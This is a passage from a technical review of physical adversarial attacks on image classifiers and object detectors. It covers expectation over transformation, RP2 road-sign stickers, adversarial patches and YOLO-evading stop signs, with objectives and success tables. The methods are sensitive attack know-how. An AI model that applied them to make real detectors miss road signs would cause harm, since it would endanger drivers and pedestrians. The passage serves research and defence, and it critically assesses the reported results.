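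They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run, it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They tested the effect of angle only in a small laboratory experiment, where one altered sign, seen from about 20 centimetres, was misclassified as a toilet at one angle.

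All these perturbations were computed on a single image, so the experiment did not test what an attacker could do by planning for a moving camera. The detector attack was also crude, pushing every YOLO output towards zero, including the box coordinates. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of this effort went into outputs unrelated to recognising a stop sign. Their title makes a stronger claim than their conclusion, which leaves open whether anyone could construct an example that works in most views. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

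### The reply

Athalye (2017) answered within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post that OpenAI published on 17 July. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but zooming in by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, this zoom about the centre moves the outermost pixels by about a third of a pixel.

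He then rescaled the picture at random during the optimisation and looked for one perturbation that worked at all the sizes. This succeeded even when he changed only the cat's pixels. After adding random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes, he produced a picture that kept its wrong label under all of them.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had raised the July objection with a fourth colleague, wrote in December that this robustness made the changes to the image easier to see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) noted that the cat made to work at many sizes had slightly blurred fur, which most people would probably miss. The cat made to work at many sizes and orientations had such obvious artefacts that they thought nearly everyone would notice the tampering.

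### Expectation over transformation

In October, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a general method they named expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their final version (2018) has the same title and twice as many simulated objects.

An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss J for one image. The usual choice for J is minus the log-probability of the target class t, so the attack raises log P(t | x + δ). EOT adds a distribution V of transformations. Each transformation v takes the picture that the attacker controls and returns an image that the model might actually receive, for example the same picture turned by ten degrees, slightly enlarged and a little darker. The attacker then optimises the average:

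maximise E_{v∼V}[log P(t | v(x + δ))] subject to E_{v∼V}[d(v(x + δ), v(x))] ≤ ε

E_{v∼V} stands for the average over views drawn from V, and d is a distance between two images.

Sharif and colleagues had already summed a loss over several photographs, and Eykholt and colleagues were averaging over photographs of real road signs at about the same time. EOT generates its views by computer, so it can use new ones at every step and needs no photographs of the object.

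The new constraint replaces the norm of δ with the distance between the altered object and the original in the same view, averaged over all views. This gives a single size to a printed pattern whose norm differs from view to view. For a solid object, x is the texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around the shape. A change to the underside then adds to the distance only in views that show the underside.

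Enforcing the bound would be awkward. After each step the attacker would have to move δ back into the set of perturbations whose average distance, over all possible views, is at most ε. Athalye and colleagues therefore use a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did for a single view:

maximise E_{v∼V}[log P(t | v(x + δ)) − λ · ‖LAB(v(x + δ)) − LAB(v(x))‖₂]

The LAB function converts an image to the LAB colour space. Both terms are now part of one average, and the attacker can estimate them from the same views.

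Nobody can compute that average exactly, since V usually contains infinitely many views. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the mean gradient over a random sample of views is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the true gradient. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step. Computing new poses takes a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each step's views in the next step.

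### Rendering as a linear map

To improve a texture, the attacker has to know how each of its pixels affects the final picture. Commercial and research renderers are complicated programs, and differentiating through one would be hard. Athalye and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the pose, the lighting and everything else that defines the view. In a simple renderer, each pixel on the screen is then a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

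v(x) = Mx + b

Each row of the matrix M holds the weights for one screen pixel. If a screen pixel falls halfway between two texture pixels, its row has two entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere. The vector b holds the background. Renderers already compute which point of the texture appears at each point of the screen, and the researchers modified one to return this information and built M from it.

The gradient with respect to the texture is then the transpose of M times the gradient with respect to the rendered image. Each texture pixel's gradient is a sum of the gradients of the screen pixels it contributes to, weighted by how much it contributes to each. Texture pixels on the far side of the object have zero gradient in that view. M and b hold for only one pose, so the program recomputes them for each new pose.

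The norm of δ is a poor measure of how much the camera image changes. By the same formula, the altered and original renderings differ by M(x + δ) + b − (Mx + b) = Mδ. The background cancels, and the remaining difference depends on the pose. The same change to the texture affects many pixels when that part faces the camera from close by, and almost none when it is seen edge-on.

### Why the distance is in LAB

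Image files store colours as amounts of red, green and blue. Two pairs of colours can be equally far apart in those numbers, yet one pair can look much more different than the other. The LAB colour space, which dates from 1976, describes a colour by its lightness and its positions on a green-to-red and a blue-to-yellow axis. L2 suits this space because its designers spaced the colours so that Euclidean distance roughly matches the difference people perceive.

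Athalye and colleagues chose this distance to make the changes hard to see, but like the ordinary pixel norms, it does not measure smoothness. They did not test whether viewers noticed the changes. They describe many of their adversarial examples as indistinguishable from the originals and others as noticeably changed, and they claim only that a person can still identify the original object in all of them. From 2018 on, other researchers tested LAB and other perceptual distances against human judgement.

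### Flat images, simulated objects and two prints

All the experiments used Inception v3 and randomly chosen target classes. For the flat images, Athalye and colleagues made one adversarial version of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4. On average, the model gave the target label in 96.4% of these views. It gave the correct label in 0.9% of them, compared with 70.0% for the original pictures under the same transformations.

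The researchers also simulated ten digital models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and computed a texture for each of 20 target classes per model. Across 100 random poses per object, the 200 textures produced the target label 83.4% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the flat images, because the attack worked much less often on a minority of objects. For each object and target, the researchers tried four values of λ and kept the smallest that gave over 90% success on a separate sample of views. The average below 90% suggests that none of the four values reached that threshold for some combinations.

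They then ordered a turtle and a baseball from a commercial colour 3D printing service. They widened the distribution of views to include camera noise, brighter and dimmer light, and random errors in each colour channel to simulate the printer's colour errors. Sharif and colleagues' colour correction assumes that a printer makes the same error every time, but the 3D prints differed from one another. EOT instead looks for a texture that tolerates a range of errors. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a more exact model of its gamut, would have allowed smaller perturbations.

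The table shows how the model labelled 100 photographs of each object. The researchers took the photographs while walking around the object and moving it up and down. The model had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

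Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. The turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the baseball was sometimes labeled as coffee. If the attacks are counted as untargeted, so that any wrong label is a success, they succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs.

According to LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a blog post by the same team, the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint". The photographs support a slightly weaker claim. They also come from only two objects, so they show that such objects can exist but give little evidence of how often a printed object would work as well as a simulated one.

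### Two distances that do not compare

Athalye and colleagues report an average L2 distance per pixel, in LAB color space, of 5.6×10⁻⁵ across 1,000 altered flat images and 5.9×10⁻³ across 200 simulated textured objects. Taken at face value, the simulated objects needed changes about a hundred times as large.

That ratio is probably unreliable. Athalye and colleagues' 2017 version gives the same distance for the flat images, 5.6×10⁻⁵, but describes it as an RGB distance. Its mean for the solid objects, over 100 examples, is barely larger, at 6.5×10⁻⁵. The sample pictures in that version are captioned with distances of about 0.2 to 0.3, several thousand times their reported average, so the captions and the table must use different scales.

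A per-pixel distance can mislead even when everyone uses the same colour space. If it is the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, then making the same change to every pixel of an image with four times as many pixels doubles the norm but halves the per-pixel distance. Comparing distances for a texture and a photograph of different sizes therefore requires a common definition.

### More views, larger perturbations

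Athalye and colleagues also report that, in general, a wider distribution of views requires a larger perturbation, which further supports the claim that solid objects need larger changes. They say that an example that withstands only rotation by up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that also withstands shifts and rescaling.

A two-pixel example shows why fooling a model in more views can require a larger perturbation, and how the increase depends on the norm. Suppose the model's score has weights (4, 0) in view A and (0, 4) in view B, as if the camera saw the front of an object and then its back. In each view, the label flips when the score rises by 4. The perturbation (1, 0) flips the label only in view A, and its size is 1 under L1, L2 and L∞. Flipping the label in both views takes (1, 1), whose size is 2 under L1, √2 under L2 and still 1 under L∞.

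| Perturbation | Score change in A | Score change in B | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the second view doubles the L1 norm, raises the L2 norm by 41% and leaves the L∞ norm unchanged. With n views that each depend on a different pixel, L1 grows to n and L2 to √n, while L∞ stays at 1. An L∞ bound is therefore the least restrictive of the three when views depend on separate parts of an object.

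The perturbations (2, 0) and (1, 1) both raise the average score by 4, but (2, 0) overshoots in view A and has no effect in view B. An attacker who maximised the average score under an L1 limit would have no reason to prefer either one. The perturbation (1, 1) has the smaller L2 and L∞ norms.

The logarithm in EOT's objective also favors (1, 1) over (2, 0). If the model chooses between two classes and converts its score to a probability with the softmax, (1, 1) brings the target's probability to 50% in both views. With (2, 0) the probability is about 98% in view A and 2% in view B, so the average is still 50%. But the average log-probability is −0.69 for (1, 1) and −2.02 for (2, 0), because the logarithm drops steeply as the target's probability approaches zero. The distance term does not separate the two perturbations if each view shows only one of the pixels, since the average distance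 that the camera sees is then 1 for both. Squaring the distance before averaging would give 1 for (1, 1) and 2 for (2, 0). Athalye and colleagues squared it in 2017 but not in the final version.

Real views overlap, and a change that helps fool the model in one view can hurt in another. If the weights are (4, −2) in view A and (−2, 4) in view B, fooling view A alone takes an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.89 or an L∞ norm of 0.67, depending on which norm the attacker minimises. Fooling both requires the perturbation (2, 2), the smallest solution under all three norms. Its norms are 4, 2.83 and 2, so each one, including L∞, is at least three times as large as for view A alone.

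If view B had the weights (−4, 0), no perturbation would work for both views, because the first pixel would have to rise for view A and fall for view B. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of two ways EOT can fail; the other is a size limit that is too tight. Their example of the first is a "view" that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would erase any pattern.

### Small changes for one frame, large ones for a drive

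Lu and colleagues provided the more direct evidence in December with experiments on Faster R-CNN, another object detector. They needed only a tiny change to hide a stop sign or a face in one image. To hide it in several views, they averaged the detector's confidence over video frames, much as EOT averages over generated views, and the resulting changes were large and obvious.

Their tests on a face detector show that a perturbation that is too small can fail on new frames. A small perturbation computed on 60 frames hid the face in all of them, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 new frames. A large perturbation also hid the face in all 60, and the detector found it in only one of the new frames. The small perturbation had fitted the particular frames rather than the range of views. Drawing fresh views at every step, as EOT does, makes this overfitting harder.

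For stop signs, they made three patterns, each covering the whole sign. They tested the patterns first by inserting them into videos, then by printing them and driving past. The table shows how often the detector still found the sign and, for comparison, how often it found an ordinary sign near the printed one.

| Pattern | Inserted into video | Printed | Ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 of 110 frames | 65% | 58% |
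| L2 penalty, stopped early | 10 of 110 frames | 43% | 48% |
| L2 penalty, long optimisation | 1 of 40 frames | 37% | 74% |

The patterns from the short optimisations worked well in the video files but made little difference in print. The long optimisation produced a much more extreme pattern, the only one that clearly lowered detection on the road. The comparison is rough because the printed signs were 30 inches across and the ordinary ones 20, which should have made the altered signs easier to find. Lu and colleagues suggest that poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may also explain part of the success.

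The L2 penalty was meant to make the perturbation small, but it didn't, though it greatly changed how the pattern looked. A penalty can only affect which of the working perturbations the optimization finds, and in these experiments none that worked across views was small.

Lu and colleagues suspect that a small perturbation works by adding up many tiny numerical contributions, which any disturbance upsets, while a large one works by presenting a pattern the network recognises. When they halved the resolution of the images and then restored it, the detector found the sign again in all ten images with small single-image perturbations, but in only 8 of 110 frames with the pattern they had made for many views without a penalty.

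The EOT results thus answered the question raised in the July paper, but for a narrower range of views than a driver sees. In the turtle and baseball experiments, the object could turn freely, but the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. The two distances in the A4 test differ by a factor of three, and a car's distance from a sign changes by a factor of ten as it approaches from 60 metres to 6. The December paper likewise describes the printed objects as fooling a classifier from many angles "at a roughly fixed distance".

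Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still call adversarial examples a "huge risk" for automated driving and describe the perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes. In the 2017 stop-sign experiments, however, the one perturbation that clearly worked from a moving car was plainly visible, although perturbations small enough to escape notice worked in a single image.

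## 2017 to 2018: road signs, masks and the use of two norms

In the same summer of 2017, a team from four American universities photographed real road signs, rather than generating views by computer as EOT does, and looked for one perturbation that would work in all the photographs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) presented the first version of their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). The final version (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) added a procedure that uses the L1 norm to find where a sign is vulnerable, then the L2 norm to compute the sticker that goes there.

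### The objective, term by term

For a target class t, the final version of RP2 solves:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + E_{xᵢ∼X}[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)]

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the model's input. Multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel removes every change outside the permitted area, so the optimiser cannot alter the street behind the sign. NPS is Sharif and colleagues' penalty for colours that are hard to print.

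The last term averages the loss over X, a set of images of the sign. Some are photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Others are copies altered by computer, with random crops, brightness changes and small geometric distortions. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because simulated changes may miss some physical effects. However, the photographs show only the clean sign, and the program adds the perturbation afterwards, so they capture how the camera records the sign but not how light falls on the printed sticker.

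Tᵢ is the alignment function. If the sign is tilted by ten degrees in photograph i, Tᵢ tilts the perturbation by ten degrees too, so it stays on the same part of the sign. The 2017 version had no such function. It cropped and resized the photographs, which lined up the signs only roughly, and then added the same grid of changes to each one.

RP2 applies the norm to the flat design before alignment, so a change incurs the same penalty however it appears to the camera. Athalye and colleagues instead measured the change separately in each view, so a change that the camera could hardly see added little to their penalty. RP2's penalty is simpler to compute, but it does not reflect how the change looks from the road.

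### An L1 map, then an L2 sticker

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the same kind of sticker worked better in some places on a sign than in others. To find the better places, they first ran the optimisation with an L1 penalty and a mask covering the whole sign. They then drew a smaller mask where the changes were concentrated and ran the optimisation again with an L2 penalty.

L1 suits the search because a pixel changes colour only if the change lowers the average loss by more than λ per unit. All other pixels stay exactly the same, which gives a sparse map of where the model is most sensitive.

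L2 would make a poor map, because it spreads the change over nearly every pixel that has any effect on the loss. In digital tests, *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) found that L2 perturbations looked more evenly spread than L1 ones. (They also looked more even than L∞ ones, which the linear picture would not predict.)

Spreading the perturbation becomes useful inside a mask, because the attacker will cover the whole area with a sticker anyway and has no reason to leave parts of it the colour of the sign.

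A made-up sign with six cells illustrates both effects. The cells' average weights in the target class's score, taken over the photographs, are 1, 4, 3, 1, 0.5 and 3.5. The label flips when the score rises by 8, and no cell can change by more than 1.

| Norm and mask | Change to the six cells | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| L1, whole sign | (0, 1, 0.17, 0, 0, 1) | 1.42 |
| L2, whole sign | (0.20, 0.81, 0.61, 0.20, 0.10, 0.71) | 1.27 |
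| L2, mask on cells 2, 3 and 6 | (0, 0.86, 0.64, 0, 0, 0.75) | 1.31 |

The L1 solution changes only cells 2, 3 and 6. The L2 solution changes all six cells, so it could not be applied as a few stickers. Restricting the L2 perturbation to cells 2, 3 and 6 makes it only 3% larger. A mask on the other three cells would fail, because even the largest possible changes there raise the score by only 2.5.

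Using L1 again inside the mask would reproduce the first row, in which cell 3 hardly changes and the attack depends on two cells at their limits. If dirt covered cell 2, the L1 solution would lose 4 of its 8 points, and the masked L2 solution would lose 3.4. This advantage for L2 is small and depends on which cell the dirt covers.

An L1 map shows places where an attack works, but others may work too. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested this on digital images by capping how far any single pixel could move. It compared each successful capped attack with an uncapped one on the same image, at about the same L1 norm. With the cap, the median effective number of changed pixels rose from 37 to 90 on CIFAR-10 and from 502 to 981 on ImageNet, while the largest change fell to about a fifth of its uncapped size. The same total change could therefore fool the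 model when spread over about twice as many pixels. This hardly matters for placing a sticker, which needs only one good location, but it matters more when the map is used to identify the model's weak points.

It is also hard to tell how much the L1 map contributed to RP2's results. The 2017 version reported the same success rates for the poster and sticker attacks on stop signs without describing an L1 search. It described only masks shaped like graffiti or abstract art, and it did not specify the value of p in its norm.

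### Fifteen positions and a drive

The team tested two kinds of printed attack. In the poster attack, they printed a complete altered sign at full size, cut it out and laid it over a real one. In the sticker attack, they printed only the perturbation and stuck it to a real sign.

The team trained the main target model on LISA, a collection of American road-sign images. The model had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, sorted signs into 17 classes and was 91% accurate on test images. They trained the second model on a German collection, after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it was about 95% accurate. Both models became standard targets for later studies, according to the 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

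In the lab test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted a position only if the model correctly classified a clean sign from there. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car approaching the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives targeted success rates. For the stop signs, the target was a particular speed-limit sign.

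| Attack | Model | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, whole stop sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Fainter poster, Right Turn sign | American | 73.3% | not reported |
| Graffiti-shaped stickers, stop sign | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers, stop sign | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, stop sign | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The team computed the stickers for the German model separately, using that model's own gradients, so the last row is not a transfer attack.

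With only 15 photographs, each one changes the measured success rate by 6.7 percentage points. If the photographs were independent, an attack that works 82% of the time would still succeed in all 15 in about one of every twenty such tests. Five of the photographs were taken 5 feet from the sign and three more from 10 feet, whereas a moving car spends most of its approach farther away.

That choice of positions lowered the score of the graffiti-shaped stickers. Evtimov and colleagues list the result for every photograph. Four of the five failures were at 5 feet, and the fifth was at 10 feet and 30 degrees. The attack succeeded in every photograph taken from 15 feet or farther. In the July paper, Lu and colleagues had similarly found that their coarsest perturbation fooled a sign classifier better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

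The model's confidence in the target class shows differences between the attacks that the success rates do not. It averaged 81% for the whole-sign poster, 62% for the abstract stickers and 48% for the graffiti-shaped ones. The poster and the abstract stickers both had a 100% success rate in the lab, but only the stickers, which had less margin, succeeded less often on the road.

For the Right Turn poster, the team tried to make the change fainter by raising λ and limiting the mask to the arrow, reasoning that a perturbation would be easy to see on the sign's plain background. The 2017 version reports a targeted success rate of 66.7% (10 of 15 photographs), and the final version reports 73.3% (11 of 15). In the 2017 test, the model misclassified every photograph, labeling ten as a stop sign and five as an "added lane" sign. Evtimov and colleagues suspect that warning signs look so much alike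 that a small change is enough to cause a misclassification.

The whole-sign poster is harder to reconcile with the other experiments of 2017. Evtimov and colleagues describe the change as small and noticeable only to very careful observers, yet it worked at every distance and angle tested, while Lu and colleagues' printed stop signs mostly failed. Averaging over 34 photographs is one obvious reason. Another may be the model's low input resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. The team enlarged the perturbation from that grid to a 30-inch sign, so each pixel became a patch about an inch wide, and a pattern that coarse can survive a good deal of blur. The model also had only 17 classes and received a neatly cropped sign, whereas the detectors in Lu and colleagues' experiments had to find the sign in the street first.

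### The effect of looser cropping

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the image in the same way as in the photographs used for the optimisation. An automatic system would be less consistent. When they cropped the images more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers' targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the American model and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The models still mislabelled the signs in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, so less exact cropping mostly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label they gave.

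In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) ran a similar drive-by test with automatic cropping. A program looked for circles in every fifth video frame, cut them out and passed them to a classifier trained on German signs. Two altered speed-limit signs, each printed 30 inches wide, produced the target label in 93% of the frames in which the program found a sign. Sitawarin and colleagues add that the task may have been easy because the target was another speed-limit sign.

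Wiyatno and colleagues cite several studies that found altered signs of this kind posed no threat to object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, however, Evtimov and collaborators report extending RP2 to attack a detector.

### Hiding a visible change

Evtimov and colleagues expected physical limits on how faint a perturbation could be, since the camera has to record it. So they made their sticker perturbations visible, but in a shape that people would ignore. Xu and colleagues later made prints that worked with an L∞ bound of only 4 levels out of 255, so the limit is lower than it seemed in 2017.

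The mask limits the L0 norm because only pixels where the mask is one can change. But two masks of the same area can look entirely different. One might spell out words like graffiti, while the other might scatter the same number of pixels over the sign. None of the four norms measures this difference.

Earlier attacks using spectacle frames had already confined the perturbation to a fixed area, but the frames determined its shape. On a road sign, the attacker can choose the shape. Evtimov and colleagues thought this choice mattered more on a street, where any number of people may look at a sign, than in face recognition, which they expected to take place in private with few people watching.

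Sitawarin and colleagues extended the idea by dropping the norm penalty. They started from a blank coloured disc, drew a mask in the shape of a heart, a star or a phrase, and let the optimiser fill it with any colours. They describe this as moving the constraint from the norm of the perturbation "to its location instead". The attack was less successful in simulation than altering a commercial logo under a norm penalty. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes later work on traffic signs that imitated rust, snow and shadows.

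Evtimov and colleagues did not test whether people overlook graffiti-like stickers. They left a study with human observers to future work, and Eykholt and colleagues did not carry one out for the final paper. The claim that the stickers escape notice rests on the argument that people are used to vandalised signs and disregard the damage. This is plausible for a driver who passes the sign once, but less so for a road crew, whose job may include removing graffiti.

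The resemblance may also make the attack less effective. On the American model, the stickers shaped like words were less successful than the abstract ones, perhaps because the letters limited where the changes could go. But the abstract stickers also had the advantage of being made wider than the computed ones. The team widened them because they were small and, after resizing, came out narrower in photographs taken at steeper angles. The sticker that scored 100% therefore differed slightly from the solution to the objective.

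### Changing only the norm

The RP2 team used L1 and L2 for different tasks and never compared them, for example by printing and photographing an L1 sticker and an L2 sticker for the same mask. The posters and stickers differ in area, strength, colour and how the team applied them, so comparing their success rates does not show which norm works better in print.

Sitawarin and colleagues came closer. They minimise

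c · (average loss over simulated views) + max(‖δ‖ₚ, L)

where c weights the loss. The constant L is a floor. Once the norm falls to L, shrinking the perturbation further no longer improves the objective, and the optimiser has no reason to do it. They added the floor because very small perturbations can disappear in printing and filming. It turns the norm into a means of keeping a perturbation large enough as well as small enough.

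The researchers then changed the norm and tested 440 targeted attacks on traffic signs, first with the attacked images unaltered and then with random changes in perspective, brightness and size. They did not print any of the images. The "share kept" is the success rate with these changes divided by the success rate without them.

| Norm in the penalty | Unchanged image | Simulated views | Share kept | Average L1 norm |
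|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 54.3% | 36.7% | 67% | 37.7 |
| L2, higher c | 27.0% | 15.1% | 56% | 76.7 |
| L2, lower c | 14.0% | 7.8% | 55% | 54.1 |
| L∞ | 43.4% | 24.4% | 56% | 162.8 |

L1 has the best result in every column, but the comparison favours it. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned the other settings by hand using L1, then chose a new c and a new floor for each of the other norms. This tuning matters, since changing c alone halved the success rate between the two L2 rows. They also measured perturbation size in L1, which an attack that minimises L1 will keep low. They call the best choice of norm an open question and ask for user studies to determine which norm best matches what people see.

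They also compared two attacks with perturbations of nearly equal size. On 1,000 test signs, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with an average L1 norm of 30.5 succeeded in 46.7% of simulated views. Their own attack, which averages the loss over views, had an L1 norm of 31.4 and succeeded in 95.5%. Perturbations of almost the same size can evidently differ by a factor of two in success rate, depending on the conditions they were optimised for.

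The 2026 ballot study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, is still the closest to a controlled test of printed attacks, and L1 did best on three of its four research models. The researchers tried to make the norms comparable by visibility. They had six election-security experts look at printed examples and pick the strongest perturbation they considered imperceptible, then used the most common choice for each attack on all four models.

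The L1 attack beat the L2 attack on three models, but only narrowly on two of them. On CaiT, a transformer model, 50.1% of images were still classified correctly after the L1 attack and 50.3% after the L2 attack. On ResNet-20, neither attack had much effect, and 97.1% of images were still classified correctly after the L1 attack. The gap was large only on VGG-16, where the figures were 70.8% for L1 and 94.6% for L2.

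That gap depends on the shared visibility level. For VGG-16 alone, the experts most often chose an L1 bound of 8, well below the 20 that the researchers used. At 8, the model classified 94.4% of the printed images correctly, about the same as after the L2 attack at the experts' most common bound. For CaiT, no expert accepted an L1 bound above 4, and at 4 the model still classified 74.6% correctly. The L1 attack's advantage in print may therefore be due in good part to a bound that allowed more visible perturbations for L1 than for the other norms on some models.

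The ballot images were also tested in a single flatbed-style view, and were aligned and run through a denoising program before classification. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that kept the object and mask the same, changed only the norm, and photographed the printed perturbations over a range of distances and angles. A fair comparison would have to set the bounds so that observers notice the perturbations equally often under each norm, and nobody has measured how often observers notice them on road signs.

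## From late 2017: patches with no limit on pixel change, and patterns made to look ordinary

The RP2 stickers on road signs were plainly visible, but the objective used to produce them still penalised the norm of the perturbation. At the end of 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped this penalty in *Adversarial Patch*. Their attack covers a small part of the scene with an adversarial patch, a printed sticker whose pixels can take any colour. Later researchers mostly accepted that a printed attack would be visible, and some tried to make it look ordinary.

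### A sticker that works in any picture

Brown and colleagues compute the patch p for a target class t by solving:

maximise E_{x∼X, v∼V, l∼L}[log P(t | A(p, x, l, v))]

X is a set of training images, V is a distribution of rotations and scales, and L is a distribution of positions. The function A rotates and resizes the patch and pastes it into image x at position l. The method is expectation over transformation with an added average over images. Because of that average, the patch has to work regardless of what is next to it, so an attacker doesn't need a photograph of the scene.

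The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so within its outline the perturbation δ is p − x, the patch's pixel values minus the original image's. The same sticker therefore has a different δ on a white wall than on a dark table, and most norms of δ differ too. The patch's area stays fixed, so the L0 norm can't exceed the number of pixels it covers.

The other norms are a poor guide to how noticeable such a change is. Suppose a patch covers 5% of an image and shifts every value it covers by half the full range, while a faint haze shifts every value in the image by 16 of the 255 levels. The patch's L∞ norm is eight times that of the haze and its L2 norm is 1.8 times as large, but its L1 norm is only 40% as large, even though anyone would notice the patch.

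Brown and colleagues think the attack works because each training photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several things, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. A patch can be more salient to the network than any real object. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it reported a toaster with 99% confidence. In digital tests, pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patch, so the patch does more than depict its target. This result is consistent with the salience explanation but doesn't prove it.

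### Success and patch size

To measure the effect of patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted patches of each size at random positions into 400 test images. They optimised one patch against five ImageNet classifiers together, others against a single classifier, and others against four of the five, testing these last patches on the remaining classifier. They plotted the success rates as curves but did not give the numbers. They note that a patch has to be much larger than the changes needed to fool a classifier on one known image. Another team had fooled a classifier on most images of 32 by 32 pixels by changing a single pixel, or 0.1% of the image, but that attack was untargeted and computed separately for each image.

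In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested a related attack that disguises its pattern. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures and varied the side of the square they could alter from 40 to 120 pixels, a ninefold increase in area. Enlarging the square raised the success rate by up to 40%, while giving the attack more weight in the objective raised it by at most 20%.

Brown and colleagues also tested the printed patch on a phone app it was not designed for, and it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they left out the printability terms that Sharif and colleagues introduced.

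Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches. One version keeps the patch within an L∞ distance ε of a chosen picture. Another minimises the L2 distance to a tie-dye pattern, inside a mask shaped like a peace sign. In both, the norm measures how far the patch is from its disguise, rather than how much the patch changes the scene. They report that the disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, lists patches that resemble QR codes as another attempt to make patches less suspicious.

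### Object detectors and their many boxes

The early road-sign attacks failed against object detectors because a detector has to find an object before it labels it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the RP2 signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so a pattern has to work despite shifts in the box as well as changes in distance, angle and light.

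Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to the problem. Their target, YOLO v2, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. Each box comes with its position, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. If even one box still reports a stop sign with enough confidence, the attack has failed. The researchers therefore used this loss for an image x:

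J(x) = max_{s,b} P(stop sign | cell s, box b)

Minimising J lowers the probability of whichever box has the highest, until another box overtakes it. This is more efficient than lowering every output, the approach Lu and colleagues took in July 2017.

The first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so the team placed and rotated it at random during the optimisation. They also replaced the norm. With an Lp norm in the objective, the perturbations came out very pixelated, which hurt the attack more the farther away the camera was. The new objective was:

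minimise λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E[J]

The 2016 spectacle-frame objective already included total variation (TV), and here it replaced the norm. Eykholt and colleagues describe the norm in RP2 as a way to smooth the perturbation, though none of the usual norms measures smoothness.

Smoothness matters more for detectors because they do not enlarge a distant sign before processing it. If a sign is 200 pixels wide in the image at 5 feet, it is about 33 pixels wide at 30 feet, and each of those pixels averages roughly 36 pixels from the closer view. This averaging removes fine detail that alternates between light and dark.

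The team filmed a full-size poster of an altered stop sign, and a real sign with two rectangular stickers, while approaching from 30 feet. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
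|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 86% | 73% | 86% | 40% |
| Stickers | 85% | 63% | 59% | 19% |

Each figure comes from 209 to 249 frames of a few seconds of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the figures are less precise than they would be with that many independent frames. The team also gives no rate for an unaltered sign. In Lu and colleagues' tests with small printed signs, YOLO missed many unaltered ones at the longer distance, so the perturbation may not have caused all of the failures here.

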